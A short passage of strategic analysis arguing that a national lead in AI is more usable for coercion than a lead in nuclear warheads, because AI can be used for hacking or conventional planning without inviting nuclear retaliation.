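A lead in AI would be easier to use than a lead in warheads. A government can use AI to hack a ministry or plan a better conventional campaign without exposing its own cities to immediate destruction, so AI might give it leverage even though nuclear threats have a poor record. That record is more relevant to demands that threaten a rival's survival, because the rival could respond with whatever nuclear weapons it had left.
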